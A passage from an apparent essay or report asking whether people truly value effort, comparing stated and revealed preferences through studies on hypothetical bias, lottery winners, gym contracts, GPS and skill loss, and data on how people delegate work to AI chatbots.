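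The researchers would have to use the original rankings throughout the year. De Bellis and colleagues wonder whether people got used to earlier inventions, such as kitchen appliances and cruise control, and found meaning elsewhere. If so, someone who has lived with a bread machine for a year may sincerely say that baking was never very important to her. Replacing her old answer with the new one would bring back the circularity, this time because she had relabelled the activity herself.

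## When do choices and statements about effort mislead?

Someone who buys a bread machine may be making a mistake if she buys it on impulse or doesn't foresee that she'll forget how to make bread without it. The skeptic trusts choices more than statements. To judge whether that is reasonable, we need to know how each can mislead us and by how much.

### How much do people exaggerate what they would pay?

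Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. Researchers measure it as the ratio of what people say they would pay for something to what people pay when the money is real. If they say $27 and pay $20, the ratio is 1.35.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of 1.35. This was well below the factor of two or three that many people had assumed. Each study used the same method to get both values, so a change of method can't explain the gap. However, some of the 83 ratios were far higher than the median, so an individual study can be badly wrong.

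Other reviews give different averages. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies of things people buy in shops and found an average overstatement of only 21%. People may answer more accurately about a familiar product than about something they have never had to pay for, such as protecting a forest.

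Suppose an hour of Ruth's evening is worth $12 to her in other uses, and she says an hour of writing is worth $60. If we halve her figure, the writing is still worth $30, much more than $12. She would have to be exaggerating fivefold for the writing to be worth no more than the other uses. So the skeptic has good reason to discount what people say, but not to ignore it.

Ruth's statement may be less reliable than these averages suggest, because the reviews cover prices for goods, not the value of doing things. She also gives no number when she says "I like doing things myself," so any exaggeration would be hard to detect.

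On the other hand, hypothetical bias isn't specific to effort. People who overstate what they would pay for a handmade table probably also overstate what they would pay for a cleaning robot. The skeptic needs a reason to think that people exaggerate more about effort than about convenience.

### Effort makes people look good

A plausible reason is that people admire effort. In *The Moralization of Effort*, Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies with 5,502 participants and found that people treat displays of effort as a sign of good moral character.

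In one study, participants read about two factory workers, Justin and Mark, who each make about six widgets an hour. Both men work as fast as they can, and 96% of each man's widgets work flawlessly. The only difference is that Justin finds the job easy and Mark finds it hard. Participants thought Mark was the better person, although his extra effort didn't produce more or better widgets.

Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated this study with 682 people in Germany and Mexico. They found the same pattern, but most of the effects were smaller. On a seven-point scale for traits such as honesty, Mark averaged 5.23 and Justin 4.95. Tissot and Roth had expected younger people to be less impressed by useless effort but found no good evidence of this.

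If people think well of those who work hard, someone can make a good impression by saying she values hard work. This gives her a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that she is exaggerating. The participants judged two strangers in a story, and nobody asked them how much they valued effort in their own lives.

People also have a motive to play effort down. In a replication, participants in Germany and Mexico rated Justin, who found the work easier, as more competent than Mark, at 6.12 against 5.23. This gap was much bigger than the one in moral ratings. An employee who wants a promotion might therefore prefer to say that her work comes easily. The Germans thought the two men deserved about the same pay, though, and the Mexicans would have paid Justin slightly more. Celniker, who reviewed the replication before publication, called the pay results "a little perplexing", according to the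 reviews collected in Fillon (2025), *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?*

The wish to look good can distort choices as well as statements. Celniker and colleagues also found that people were more likely to choose the harder worker as a partner, so people can benefit from making a show of effort. A father who bakes for the school fair may do it because the other parents will notice. Running a dishwasher at home is better evidence in this respect, since few people see it.

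Researchers could measure how much people exaggerate their preference for effort by asking one group in front of others and a similar group anonymously. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second said they preferred to cook from scratch, the wish to look good would account for about 20 percentage points.

### What people say about winning the lottery, and what winners do

A large lottery prize removes much of the need for a wage, so researchers can compare what people say they would do after a win with what winners actually do. In a poll by Gallup (2013), about two-thirds of 1,039 American workers said they would keep working if they won $10 million, and 31% said they would stop. In three earlier polls, between 1997 and 2005, 39% to 44% said they would stop.

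Brookings' *Money alone doesn't buy happiness, work does* (2018) reports a similar result from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. 70% of respondents said they would go on working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives.

Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed actual lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa for *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, which also describes earlier surveys of winners by H. R. Kaplan.

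| People asked | Money | Share who would continue or did continue |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in the Gallup poll | $10 million, imagined | About 67% |
| Americans in the General Social Survey | Enough for a comfortable life, imagined | 70% |
| Winners surveyed by Arvey and colleagues | $3.63 million on average | 85.5% |
| Million-dollar winners in Kaplan's 1978 study | $1 million | A little over 20% |

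The two surveys of winners support opposite conclusions. In the Ohio and Iowa survey, winners were more committed to work than people say they would be, and one bus driver who had won $20 million wrote that winning would not change his work habits. But only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and some had won as little as $23,000. Kaplan's result would suggest that people greatly overstate their attachment to work, although his later survey found that only 11% of winners had quit. We can't tell from these surveys whether the two-thirds in the Gallup poll were exaggerating.

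#### Evidence from tax records

Tax records are more reliable than questionnaires because they include lottery winners who don't reply. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used Swedish records on about 200,000 lottery players. It compared people who had the same chances of winning each amount, so luck alone decided who got more.

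A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by 5.5% of average earnings. It also lowered the share of winners in work by about two percentage points and cut the working week by 1.3 hours. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, although the money could have helped some move to work they liked better.

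Americans respond more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, studied 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000. Each extra $100,000 lowered a winner's chance of having a job by 3.7 percentage points. The drop was 5.2 points for winners in the lowest quarter of incomes and 2.3 points for those in the highest. People in badly paid jobs may value the work less, but $100,000 also replaces more years of a low wage than of a high one.

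Golosov and colleagues also found that for each extra dollar a household had available in a year, it earned about 50 cents less. The skeptic can fairly point out that people used a good part of their winnings to work less.

However, most of these winners couldn't have afforded to retire. The median American prize was about $68,000 before tax, so someone who kept her job may have needed the wages. We also can't work out from these results what people would do with $10 million. At 3.7 points for each $100,000, a prize that size would lower the chance of having a job by 370 percentage points, which is impossible. The response per dollar was much smaller for large prizes.

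The Swedish winners who worked slightly less are more informative about effort. If a nurse cuts her week from 40 hours to 36 once she needs the pay less, she values the time off more than those four hours of work, but she may still find the other 36 hours worthwhile. Asking whether people would "stop working" doesn't identify those who want to work less without quitting.

#### Winners who care about their work

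Arvey and colleagues also found that winners who rated work as more central to their lives were less likely to have quit, especially if they had won a lot. This resembles the finding that keen bakers are less willing to borrow a bread machine.

The evidence is weak, though. Only 17 of the 117 winners had quit, and the statistical model used 12 factors to predict who quit. Without the other factors, there was no significant link between centrality and quitting. Winners also answered the question after deciding whether to quit, in some cases many years after. Someone who retired on her winnings may have since decided that work was never very important.

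### Planning to make an effort, and then not making it

Choices can also mislead because of present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits. Someone with this bias makes choices she didn't plan and may later regret. Suppose that going to the gym involves 6 units of trouble for her and brings 10 units of benefit afterwards, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Monday, both the trouble and the benefit of going on Tuesday are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to go. On Tuesday the trouble is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and stays at home.

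In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier looked for this pattern in the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. On average, they lost about $600 over their membership.

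Gym members typically let more than two months pass between their last visit and cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about how often they would go or how promptly they would cancel. Some people may choose a flat fee on purpose, because they are more likely to exercise if each visit is free, but that doesn't explain the delay in cancelling.

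Paying $70 a month suggests that the members cared quite a lot about exercise, though the skeptic might say that staying at home shows how little they cared. Both are choices, so the rule that choices are better evidence than statements doesn't resolve the conflict.

The burden of effort often comes before its benefit, so present bias can lead people to use labour-saving tools more than they intended. Someone who plans to cook on Thursday may be tired that day and order a pizza instead. People are most likely to make this mistake with cheap, instantly available tools, such as delivery apps and chatbots.

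Present bias would make people put off buying a dishwasher, because they pay several hundred dollars at once and save time over many years. It is therefore unlikely to make the skeptic's evidence from dishwashers misleading, though it could do so for evidence from chatbots.

### A tool can be tempting even when nobody uses it

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show how a new tool could harm people who are free to ignore it, if resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. They model a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. While she is unskilled, AI makes her more likely to succeed, but she learns only by working without it.

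The value to her of a period's work is

r − α(τ − r)² + δr′

Here r is the payoff she expects now and r′ is the payoff she expects next period, which she multiplies by δ because it comes later. The best immediate payoff she could have had is τ, so τ − r is the size of the temptation she resists, and α measures how hard she finds it to resist. Because the gap is squared, resisting a temptation twice as large is four times as hard for her.

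Surprisingly, AI can therefore make her more likely to learn. Suppose she succeeds half the time when unskilled, 90% of the time with AI, and always when skilled. The quick project pays 1 now, the long one pays the equivalent of 4 next period, and α is 3.5.

Without AI, the unskilled researcher does the long project. It is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her, minus 3.5 × 0.5² = 0.875 for resisting the quick one, which leaves 1.125. If she became skilled, the quick project would be certain to succeed and much harder to resist. The long project would then be worth only 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so she would do the quick one and get 1, which is less than the 1.125 she gets by staying unskilled.

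AI changes this by making quick success more likely while she is unskilled.

| Situation | Most she can get in a period |
|---|---|
| Unskilled, no AI available | 1.125 |
| Unskilled, using AI | 0.9 |
| Unskilled, AI available but not used | −0.06 |
| Skilled | 1 |

With AI available, staying unskilled brings her at most 0.9. If she is patient enough, she will work alone for one bad period and then get 1 in every later period. AI has led her to acquire a skill, but she is worse off than before, when she had 1.125. Anyone who saw her turn down AI and become an expert would probably think all was well.

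Fudenberg and Levine call this effect "encouragement", and their model also allows less surprising effects. The researcher may let AI do the long project and never learn to do it herself, or give up long projects because AI makes quick ones easy. She may even switch to quick projects without using AI, because resisting them has become harder. That last effect disappears if resisting gets harder only in proportion to the temptation.

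This is a theory, so we can't learn from it how many people are like this researcher. Fudenberg and Levine do cite evidence that self-control matters for digital technology. For example, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimate that self-control problems cause about 31% of social media use. If the figure for chatbots were similar, more than two-thirds of chatbot use would have some other cause.

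This model, like Becker's model of the household, leaves out process value, the value people place on doing the activity itself. Ruth cares about the writing itself, but she might still find her mornings harder with a chatbot one click away. If she never opened it, a record of her choices would show that she had refused it but not how hard it had been to refuse.

### Losing a skill without noticing

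A person can also choose a tool without knowing how it will affect her abilities. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app's instructions has less reason to remember the route.

In *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (2024), Laura Miola and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that people who use GPS more tend to know their surroundings less well and have a poorer sense of direction. But people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, so a poor sense of direction may cause heavy use rather than result from it.

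Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Habitual Use of Global Positioning System Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*. They tested 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more between the tests had a steeper decline in spatial memory, and heavy users didn't seem to have started using it because they thought they had a poor sense of direction. This supports the idea that GPS does some harm, but 13 people are too small a sample to estimate how much.

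Experiments with AI give clearer evidence of cause and effect. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students who used a version designed to give hints but not answers also did much better on the practice problems, and they did about as well on the exam as those with only books and notes.

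The students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they couldn't have weighed that loss. People who know they are losing a skill may reasonably accept it. Many adults know that calculators have made them worse at long division, and they don't mind.

Professionals can lose out in the same way. Fudenberg and Levine describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help left software engineers with less understanding and weaker skills, without making them significantly more efficient. The losses were greatest among those who handed the whole task to the AI.

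A choice is still evidence of what someone values even if it leads to a loss she didn't foresee. A driver's use of a navigation app, for example, puts an upper limit on what finding her own way is worth to her. But we can't conclude that she would choose the same way if she knew how the app would affect her memory. Her informed preference, meaning what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through, might be to use the app in strange cities and turn it off near home.

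### Adopting something because everyone else has

Someone may fully understand a product, have plenty of self-control, and still use it while wishing it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023).

Researchers first asked students how much money they would want in return for giving up a social media account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. An economist would normally conclude that the apps were worth about that much to them. But when the offer was for everyone at their college to leave, users were willing to pay an average of $28 for that to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

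These answers are consistent, because a student who quits TikTok on her own misses what her friends are talking about, but she wouldn't if they all quit together. Her use of TikTok shows that she prefers having it to being left out, but it doesn't show that she is glad it exists.

TikTok and Instagram aren't labour-saving tools, so we don't know how common such traps are with labour-saving tools. They seem unlikely with dishwashers, because Ruth loses nothing when her neighbour washes up by hand. They are more likely where people compete. If most applicants for a job send letters polished by a chatbot, someone who would rather write her own may feel that doing so would hurt her chances.

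Traps can also make people put in more effort than they want to. If Ramey is right that American parents are competing for college places, many of them might happily spend less time on homework and music lessons if all the others did too.

The law professor Tim Wu describes a looser kind of pressure in *The Tyranny of Convenience* (2018), an essay in the New York Times. He argues that convenience changes what people think of as an option. Once someone has used a washing machine, washing clothes by hand seems irrational, even if it's cheaper. And once most people have a mobile phone, living without one takes a dedication that others find eccentric. He recommends taking up hobbies and other activities that are slow and difficult.

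Wu argues that convenience can override people's real preferences, but he gives examples and doesn't try to measure the effect. In one example, he says he prefers to brew his own coffee but hardly ever does because instant coffee is so convenient. Such cases are hard to judge because the skeptic would reply that Wu actually prefers instant coffee.

### Buying too little convenience

People can also make the opposite mistake and keep doing chores they would be happier without. In *Buying Time Promotes Happiness*, Ashley Whillans and colleagues (2017) surveyed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. Those who paid others to do tasks they disliked were more satisfied with their lives, and differences in income didn't explain this.

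The researchers then gave 60 working adults in Canada $40 to spend on each of two weekends. On one weekend they had to buy something that saved them time, and on the other a material object. They were happier after the time-saving purchase. Yet when the researchers asked another 98 people how they would spend $40, only 2% mentioned saving time. Almost half of the more than 800 Dutch millionaires surveyed said they paid no one to do tasks they disliked.

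The experiment was small, and participants spent money the researchers had given them. Like Juster's ratings of enjoyment, a person's mood at the end of a Saturday doesn't reflect everything she cares about.

Even so, the results give defenders of effort reason for caution. Someone may scrub her own floor only because she would feel guilty about paying a cleaner, or because she has never thought of hiring one.

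A skeptic who holds that choices are better evidence than statements can't consistently use this as proof that people would like even more convenience than they buy. To do so, the skeptic would have to treat the millionaires' choices as a mistake and rely on what people say about their own happiness.

### When is it fair to call a choice a mistake?

A skeptic can reasonably object that anyone who dislikes what people choose can say that those people lack self-control, don't know the facts or are caught in a trap. One of these explanations will fit almost any choice, so a critic of convenience could use them to ignore everything people do. A government or company could go further and take away options that people want, claiming to know better than they do what they value.

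Evidence that a choice was a mistake shouldn't depend on disapproving of the choice. The gym members' case meets this test fairly well. They expected to go much more often than they did, and they lost money because of the contract they chose. Both facts point to a mistake, whether or not exercise is good for them.

Other errors call for different evidence. If the problem is ignorance, researchers can give people the missing facts and see whether they choose differently. For example, they could test how well a driver remembers the routes she has taken with a navigation app, show her the result, and watch what she does over the next few months. If the result doesn't bother her and she keeps using the app, we should accept that she cares more about arriving on time than about remembering the route. If the problem is a trap, researchers can offer a choice that applies to everyone, as Bursztyn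 and colleagues did.

Regret is weaker evidence because it is also a statement. Someone who says she wishes she had cooked instead of ordering a pizza may mean it, or she may say it because cooking sounds more admirable. Her regret would be more convincing if she then acted on it, such as by deleting the delivery app.

The same standard should apply to statements. A skeptic who says that people exaggerate how much they value effort because effort looks good should be able to show that these people say something different in private, or that they turn down a fair chance to make the effort.

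Wu's coffee habit would be easy to test. Suppose someone with the same habit decided each Sunday whether to stock the kitchen with instant coffee or beans for the week. If she regularly chose beans, and would even pay a little to keep instant coffee out of the house, her hurried weekday choices would be poor evidence of what she wants. If she bought instant coffee on Sundays too, the skeptic would probably be right about her.

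## What do people hand over to AI, and what do they say they want to keep?

AI programs can do work in many of the core projects that earlier tools did not affect. Some can plan, draft and revise a novel, and others compose music, make pictures or carry out research. A chatbot could take over everything Ruth does at her notebook, whereas instant coffee saves Wu a few minutes. A dishwasher handles one stage of a chore, and someone still has to cook, clear the table and put the plates away.

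AI is also a harder test of whether people value effort because it costs so little. Rich people could always hire a ghostwriter, but most people couldn't afford one, so writing their own stories showed little about whether they wanted to. Now almost anyone can get a draft in minutes. If people hand over their core projects as readily as their dishes, the main reply to the skeptic fails.

### How often do people hand over a whole task?

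The best public evidence comes from the companies that make the chatbots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a series of reports called the Economic Index. In the March 2026 edition, a program sorts each conversation into one of five types (Anthropic, 2026). Two count as "automation". In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task with little further input, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user might ask for an edited email and then for a more casual version. The other three types (working on something together, checking the user's work, and learning) count as "augmentation".

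By this measure, people work jointly with Claude about half the time. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives the joint share as 57% in January 2025. It had fallen to about 47% by August, when people handed the task over in 49% of conversations. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports that directive conversations alone rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic then found that the joint share had risen again to 52% in November, when people handed the task over in 45% of conversations. PPC Land puts the joint share at 53% in February 2026.

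So people are not steadily moving towards handing everything over, at least in chat. People who had joined at least six months earlier were also more likely than newer users to work back and forth with Claude, and much less likely to delegate whole tasks. We would expect the opposite if people put up with effort only until they learned how to avoid it. But early users include many programmers, and anyone who tried Claude and gave up has dropped out of the data.

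The chat figures also leave out a lot of delegation. Programmers increasingly use coding agents, which can work through a job on their own, and Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The June 2026 Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a single human prompt.

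The requests were similar, so people may work jointly with a chatbot partly because a chat window makes replying natural. But the chatbot and the agent attract different users, and some people who want to hand over a whole article will have picked the agent for that reason.

OpenAI sorts individual ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. A message is "asking" if the user seeks information, "doing" if she wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" if she only shares a view or feeling. In a 2025 study of about 1.1 million conversations, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to Search Engine Journal. The Independent reports that doing made up 35% of messages by the end of the study, clearly less than a year earlier.

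That fall shouldn't trouble the skeptic much, because asking can replace effort too. Someone who asks which of two jobs to take may be handing over more of their life than someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, finds that decision-making is the largest category of Americans' ChatGPT use at work, at 21.6% of requests. That figure doesn't separate people who want a second opinion from people who do whatever ChatGPT suggests.

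### How much of it is creative or personal?

Most ChatGPT requests from adults with consumer accounts are now unrelated to work. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) describes data that OpenAI released in October 2026, covering a million messages a month from these users. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Writing requests fell from 34.1% to 21.4%, while requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

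The number of writing requests probably rose even though their share fell. It would have fallen only if total requests grew by less than 59%, which is unlikely for a product that was spreading so quickly. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that people are taking their writing back. The category is also broad, covering fiction, translations, summaries and comments on the user's own text. If Ruth asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph dragged, her request would be in the same category as a request for a short story.

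Anthropic found that about 35% of conversations with Claude were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and most of that writing was fan fiction, poetry and worldbuilding (inventing the setting for a story or game).

How much requests for fan fiction count against the defender of effort depends on what people would have done without Claude. People who ask for it in their free time aren't under pressure from an employer. But a woman who wants one more story about her favourite detective may just want something to read, and she gives up no writing if she was never going to write it. The same is true of most people who ask for a picture. A man who used to write a poem for his wife every birthday and now asks Claude for one is a much better example for the skeptic, but the data don't distinguish him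 from the woman.

### What the companies can't see

Chatbot companies have no record of the tasks people never bring to a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people write a poem this month. If 900 of them never open a chatbot, and 45 of the other 100 have it write the whole poem, the company will see that 45% of people handed the task over, when the true figure is 4.5%. Ruth's novel is missing from the data for the same reason, as are the core projects that other people keep away from AI.

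OpenAI's data could also understate how much people delegate, because the company leaves out business accounts, its coding agent, and people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let it train on their data. Some of these users probably delegate a great deal.

A classifier also has only the text of a conversation, which rarely shows how much the task matters to the user. Ruth might ask for train times from Leeds in 1911 because a character in chapter nine has to catch a train. The classifier would count this as handing over a complete task, even though she needed the times for her own writing.

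Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that the public datasets lean towards casual use, and that the labs' published analyses often address questions the labs chose themselves. A company that sells a writing assistant has little reason to ask how many of its customers wish they wrote more on their own.

### What people say they want to keep

In 2024 the fantasy writer Joanna Maciejewska wrote, in a post that spread widely online, that she wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she could do art and writing, and not the other way round. She was distinguishing chores from core projects. Chatbots can write stories but can't do laundry, so we can't infer from the number of people who use them for stories which of the two tasks people would rather hand over.

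Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers a similar question about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs on a five-point scale by how much they wanted AI to do each one. The researchers had them think about losing their jobs and about losing work they enjoyed, and also asked 52 AI experts what AI was able to do.

Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks. Their most common reason, given in 69.4% of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work, which is another example of opportunity cost. In the arts, design and media, workers were positive about only 17.1% of tasks. Tax preparers were very keen to have AI schedule their appointments, while editors gave one of the lowest scores to having AI write stories and articles.

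These answers fit the reply to the skeptic well, but editors have another reason to give them. An editor whose employer can get articles from a machine may soon lose her job, and asking her about that risk can bring it to mind. Her answer may reflect worry about her salary as much as a wish to keep writing.

From April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its own users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to how they used Claude. In one open-ended question, it asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, to have careers that still mattered, or to see AI create new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their work, leaving more free time and more room for meaning elsewhere. Both groups were majorities, so some people must have been in both.

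The sample differs greatly from the general public. Around 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, only 12% were women, and the researchers excluded anyone who rarely used Claude. Asking respondents to "dream big" also invites admirable answers. The first theme mixes process value with other motives, because a person can want her career to matter for the pay or the status.

Some people hand tasks to AI while worrying that they will lose the ability to do them themselves. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews from December 2025, quotes an Israeli lawyer who still uses AI to review contracts because it saves time, but who also asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

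### Do people hand over what they say they want to keep?

We can compare survey answers with usage data for a few activities, though the two mostly cover different people.

| Activity | What people say | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing articles | Editors strongly prefer to do it themselves | 81% of Claude conversations that produce blogs or articles are for work |
| Creative work | Arts and media workers want to automate 17.1% of their tasks | Over 80% of conversations that produce creative writing are personal |
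| Tedious office work | Just over half of Claude users hope AI will take it over | Emails are 7% of what Claude produces in work conversations, and documents and reports are 20% |

The mismatch is clearest for articles. Editors want to keep writing them, yet plenty of people have Claude help with them or write them outright. Many of those people are probably marketers or business owners who need something on the company website. An editor may love writing articles while a plumber who has to post one a month to attract customers hates it, and in that case both are acting on their preferences.

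Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for little more than 1% of Claude use. The usage figures came from around the start of 2025, when programmers dominated, so the low share reflects who had taken up AI early more than what people value.

People's use of AI at work is weak evidence of how much they value doing the work themselves. An employee may let AI write her reports because her manager expects twice as many as last year, or because a colleague already does. She may then be in a trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok, which many users kept using even though they would have preferred a world without it.

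People hand over less to AI in their free time, when they can do as they like. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. Use of Claude shows a similar difference. Only 6% of personal conversations produce a document, while 25% produce an explanation and 22% a recommendation. Requests for recipes, which still leave the cooking to the person, are 2.3 times as common at six in the evening as on average.

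We would expect this if people valued doing things for themselves and gave up the effort mainly under pressure. But it could also be that people have fewer things at home that a chatbot could produce, since home life involves fewer documents than office work. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to compare the same activity in both settings, such as how much of a speech people leave to AI for a sales conference and for a sister's wedding.

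### Scientists, whose work is often a core project

Many scientists would call research the main point of their working lives, and AI can now do a good deal of it. That probably makes scientists the best group available for testing whether people keep a core project for themselves when they could hand it over to AI.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme. Reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific use. They also used ChatGPT when deciding what to investigate, the part of research one might expect them to guard most closely. 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 68% of them used it to explore or refine research ideas. In about 35% of the messages about ideas, scientists brought a specific question. In another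 36% they asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, and in 23% they asked it to propose one.

So the scientist supplied the question or the idea about 70% of the time. Scientists asked for proposals more often early on, when they were looking for a direction, than when they were working out a particular question. A scientist who asks for ten suggestions and rejects nine still has a lot to decide, so even the 23% need not mean that she let ChatGPT choose.

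Scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request called for more expertise. They may be like the bakers who would hand over the kneading but not the loaf. Or they may have learned that ChatGPT makes more mistakes on difficult requests and want to protect the result.

The pattern on Claude is similar. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of them, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis. But gathering data often means going to a laboratory or a glacier, which Claude can't do for them, so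 they may not be keeping that work by choice.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. This suggests that they don't regard research as a chore, although they may not have been free to go home earlier instead.

Not all of the scientists could take the seven hours off, because they compete for jobs and grants, and a young researcher who did might lose out to one who didn't. Senior scientists with permanent posts and no prospect of further promotion would be a fairer test. If they also spent the time on research, competition would be a poor explanation.

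### The case against frictionless AI

The psychologists Emily Zohar, Paul Bloom and Michael Inzlicht (2026) argue in *Against Frictionless AI* that AI's greatest strength, removing friction from work and relationships, is also a liability because it puts the outcome ahead of the process. It removes what psychologists call desirable difficulties, obstacles that slow people down but help them learn. They say AI may take away struggles that teach us, loneliness that prompts us to connect with others, and labour that makes life meaningful.

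These are different kinds of loss. Learning is a result of effort, and there is good evidence that using a chatbot can harm it, since the Turkish students who practised with one did worse in their exam. Loneliness is presumably useful because it prompts people to seek company, so a chatbot that eased it might leave them with fewer friends. Friendships, like learning, are a result rather than process value. Only the claim about meaningful labour is about process value, because it holds that people lose something by not doing the work, whatever the result.

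That claim is also the hardest to support with data, since not all labour is necessarily meaningful, and the labour people give up may not be the meaningful kind. The best answer is Asparouhova's point that people can move the effort they save to something better, though she didn't write it as a reply. The scientists who spent their spare hours on more research did roughly that.

Anthropic's survey gives the optimists some further support. In it, 68% of respondents felt they were learning more with AI, and people who handed over the most tasks were as likely to say so as anyone else. They were more likely than others to expect AI to make their work more meaningful over the next year.

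There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less, and Anthropic acknowledges that its users' skills could be eroding while they report the opposite. People's hopes for next year also don't show that delegating has made their work more meaningful so far. People who are enthusiastic about AI probably both delegate more and expect more from it, though the result held up when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude.

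Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can tell which efforts they would miss. If they can, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht have less to worry about, because people will drop the form-filling and keep the painting. UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* quotes Professor Gosline, a researcher who doubts that they can. She says people often don't recognise the benefit even when friction improves their performance with AI, and concludes that what they do is a better guide than what they say. But people who don't notice a benefit won't choose the friction that brings it, so if she is right, their choices will be mistaken too.

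### Do learners choose help that withholds the answer?

Some chatbots let users choose to work harder for an answer. ChatGPT's study mode and Claude's learning mode lead students through a problem with questions and hints. Students can switch back to ordinary answers at any time, so those who leave the mode on are choosing the harder way.

Neither the Economic Index nor OpenAI's topic data measures how often learners make that choice. The closest evidence is what their conversations produce. Anthropic found that 21% of coursework conversations with Claude produced a document or report and 6% an academic paper, while 20% produced an explanation and 11% educational materials. Students therefore ask for help with understanding about as often as they ask for something they could hand in. But an explanation can contain the full answer, and a student who asks for a report may only want an example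 to compare with her own.

Even good figures on study modes might not show that students value effort. Suppose 40% of students chose hints over answers in the week before a closed-book exam, but only 5% did so for homework that counted towards their grade. They would be choosing effort only when it helped their marks, which shows that they want the marks. We would learn more from an adult studying Latin in the evenings, with no exam to pass and nobody to impress. If she kept the hints on for months, she would be a lot like the woman on the train who doesn't look up the answers to her crossword.

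## What can a machine learn from choices, and what from statements?

An adult studying Latin who keeps her chatbot's hints on for months may enjoy working out the translations, or she may have forgotten the hints are on. The setting is the same in both cases, so a chatbot that adapts to its users needs some other way to tell which is true.

Value learning programs try to infer what a person wants from what she does. The designer specifies a range of things she might want and a model of how people act on their wants. The program then searches for the wants that best explain her behaviour and uses them to predict what else would suit her. The answer depends heavily on the model, which the designer can't get from her behaviour alone.

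### Inverse reinforcement learning

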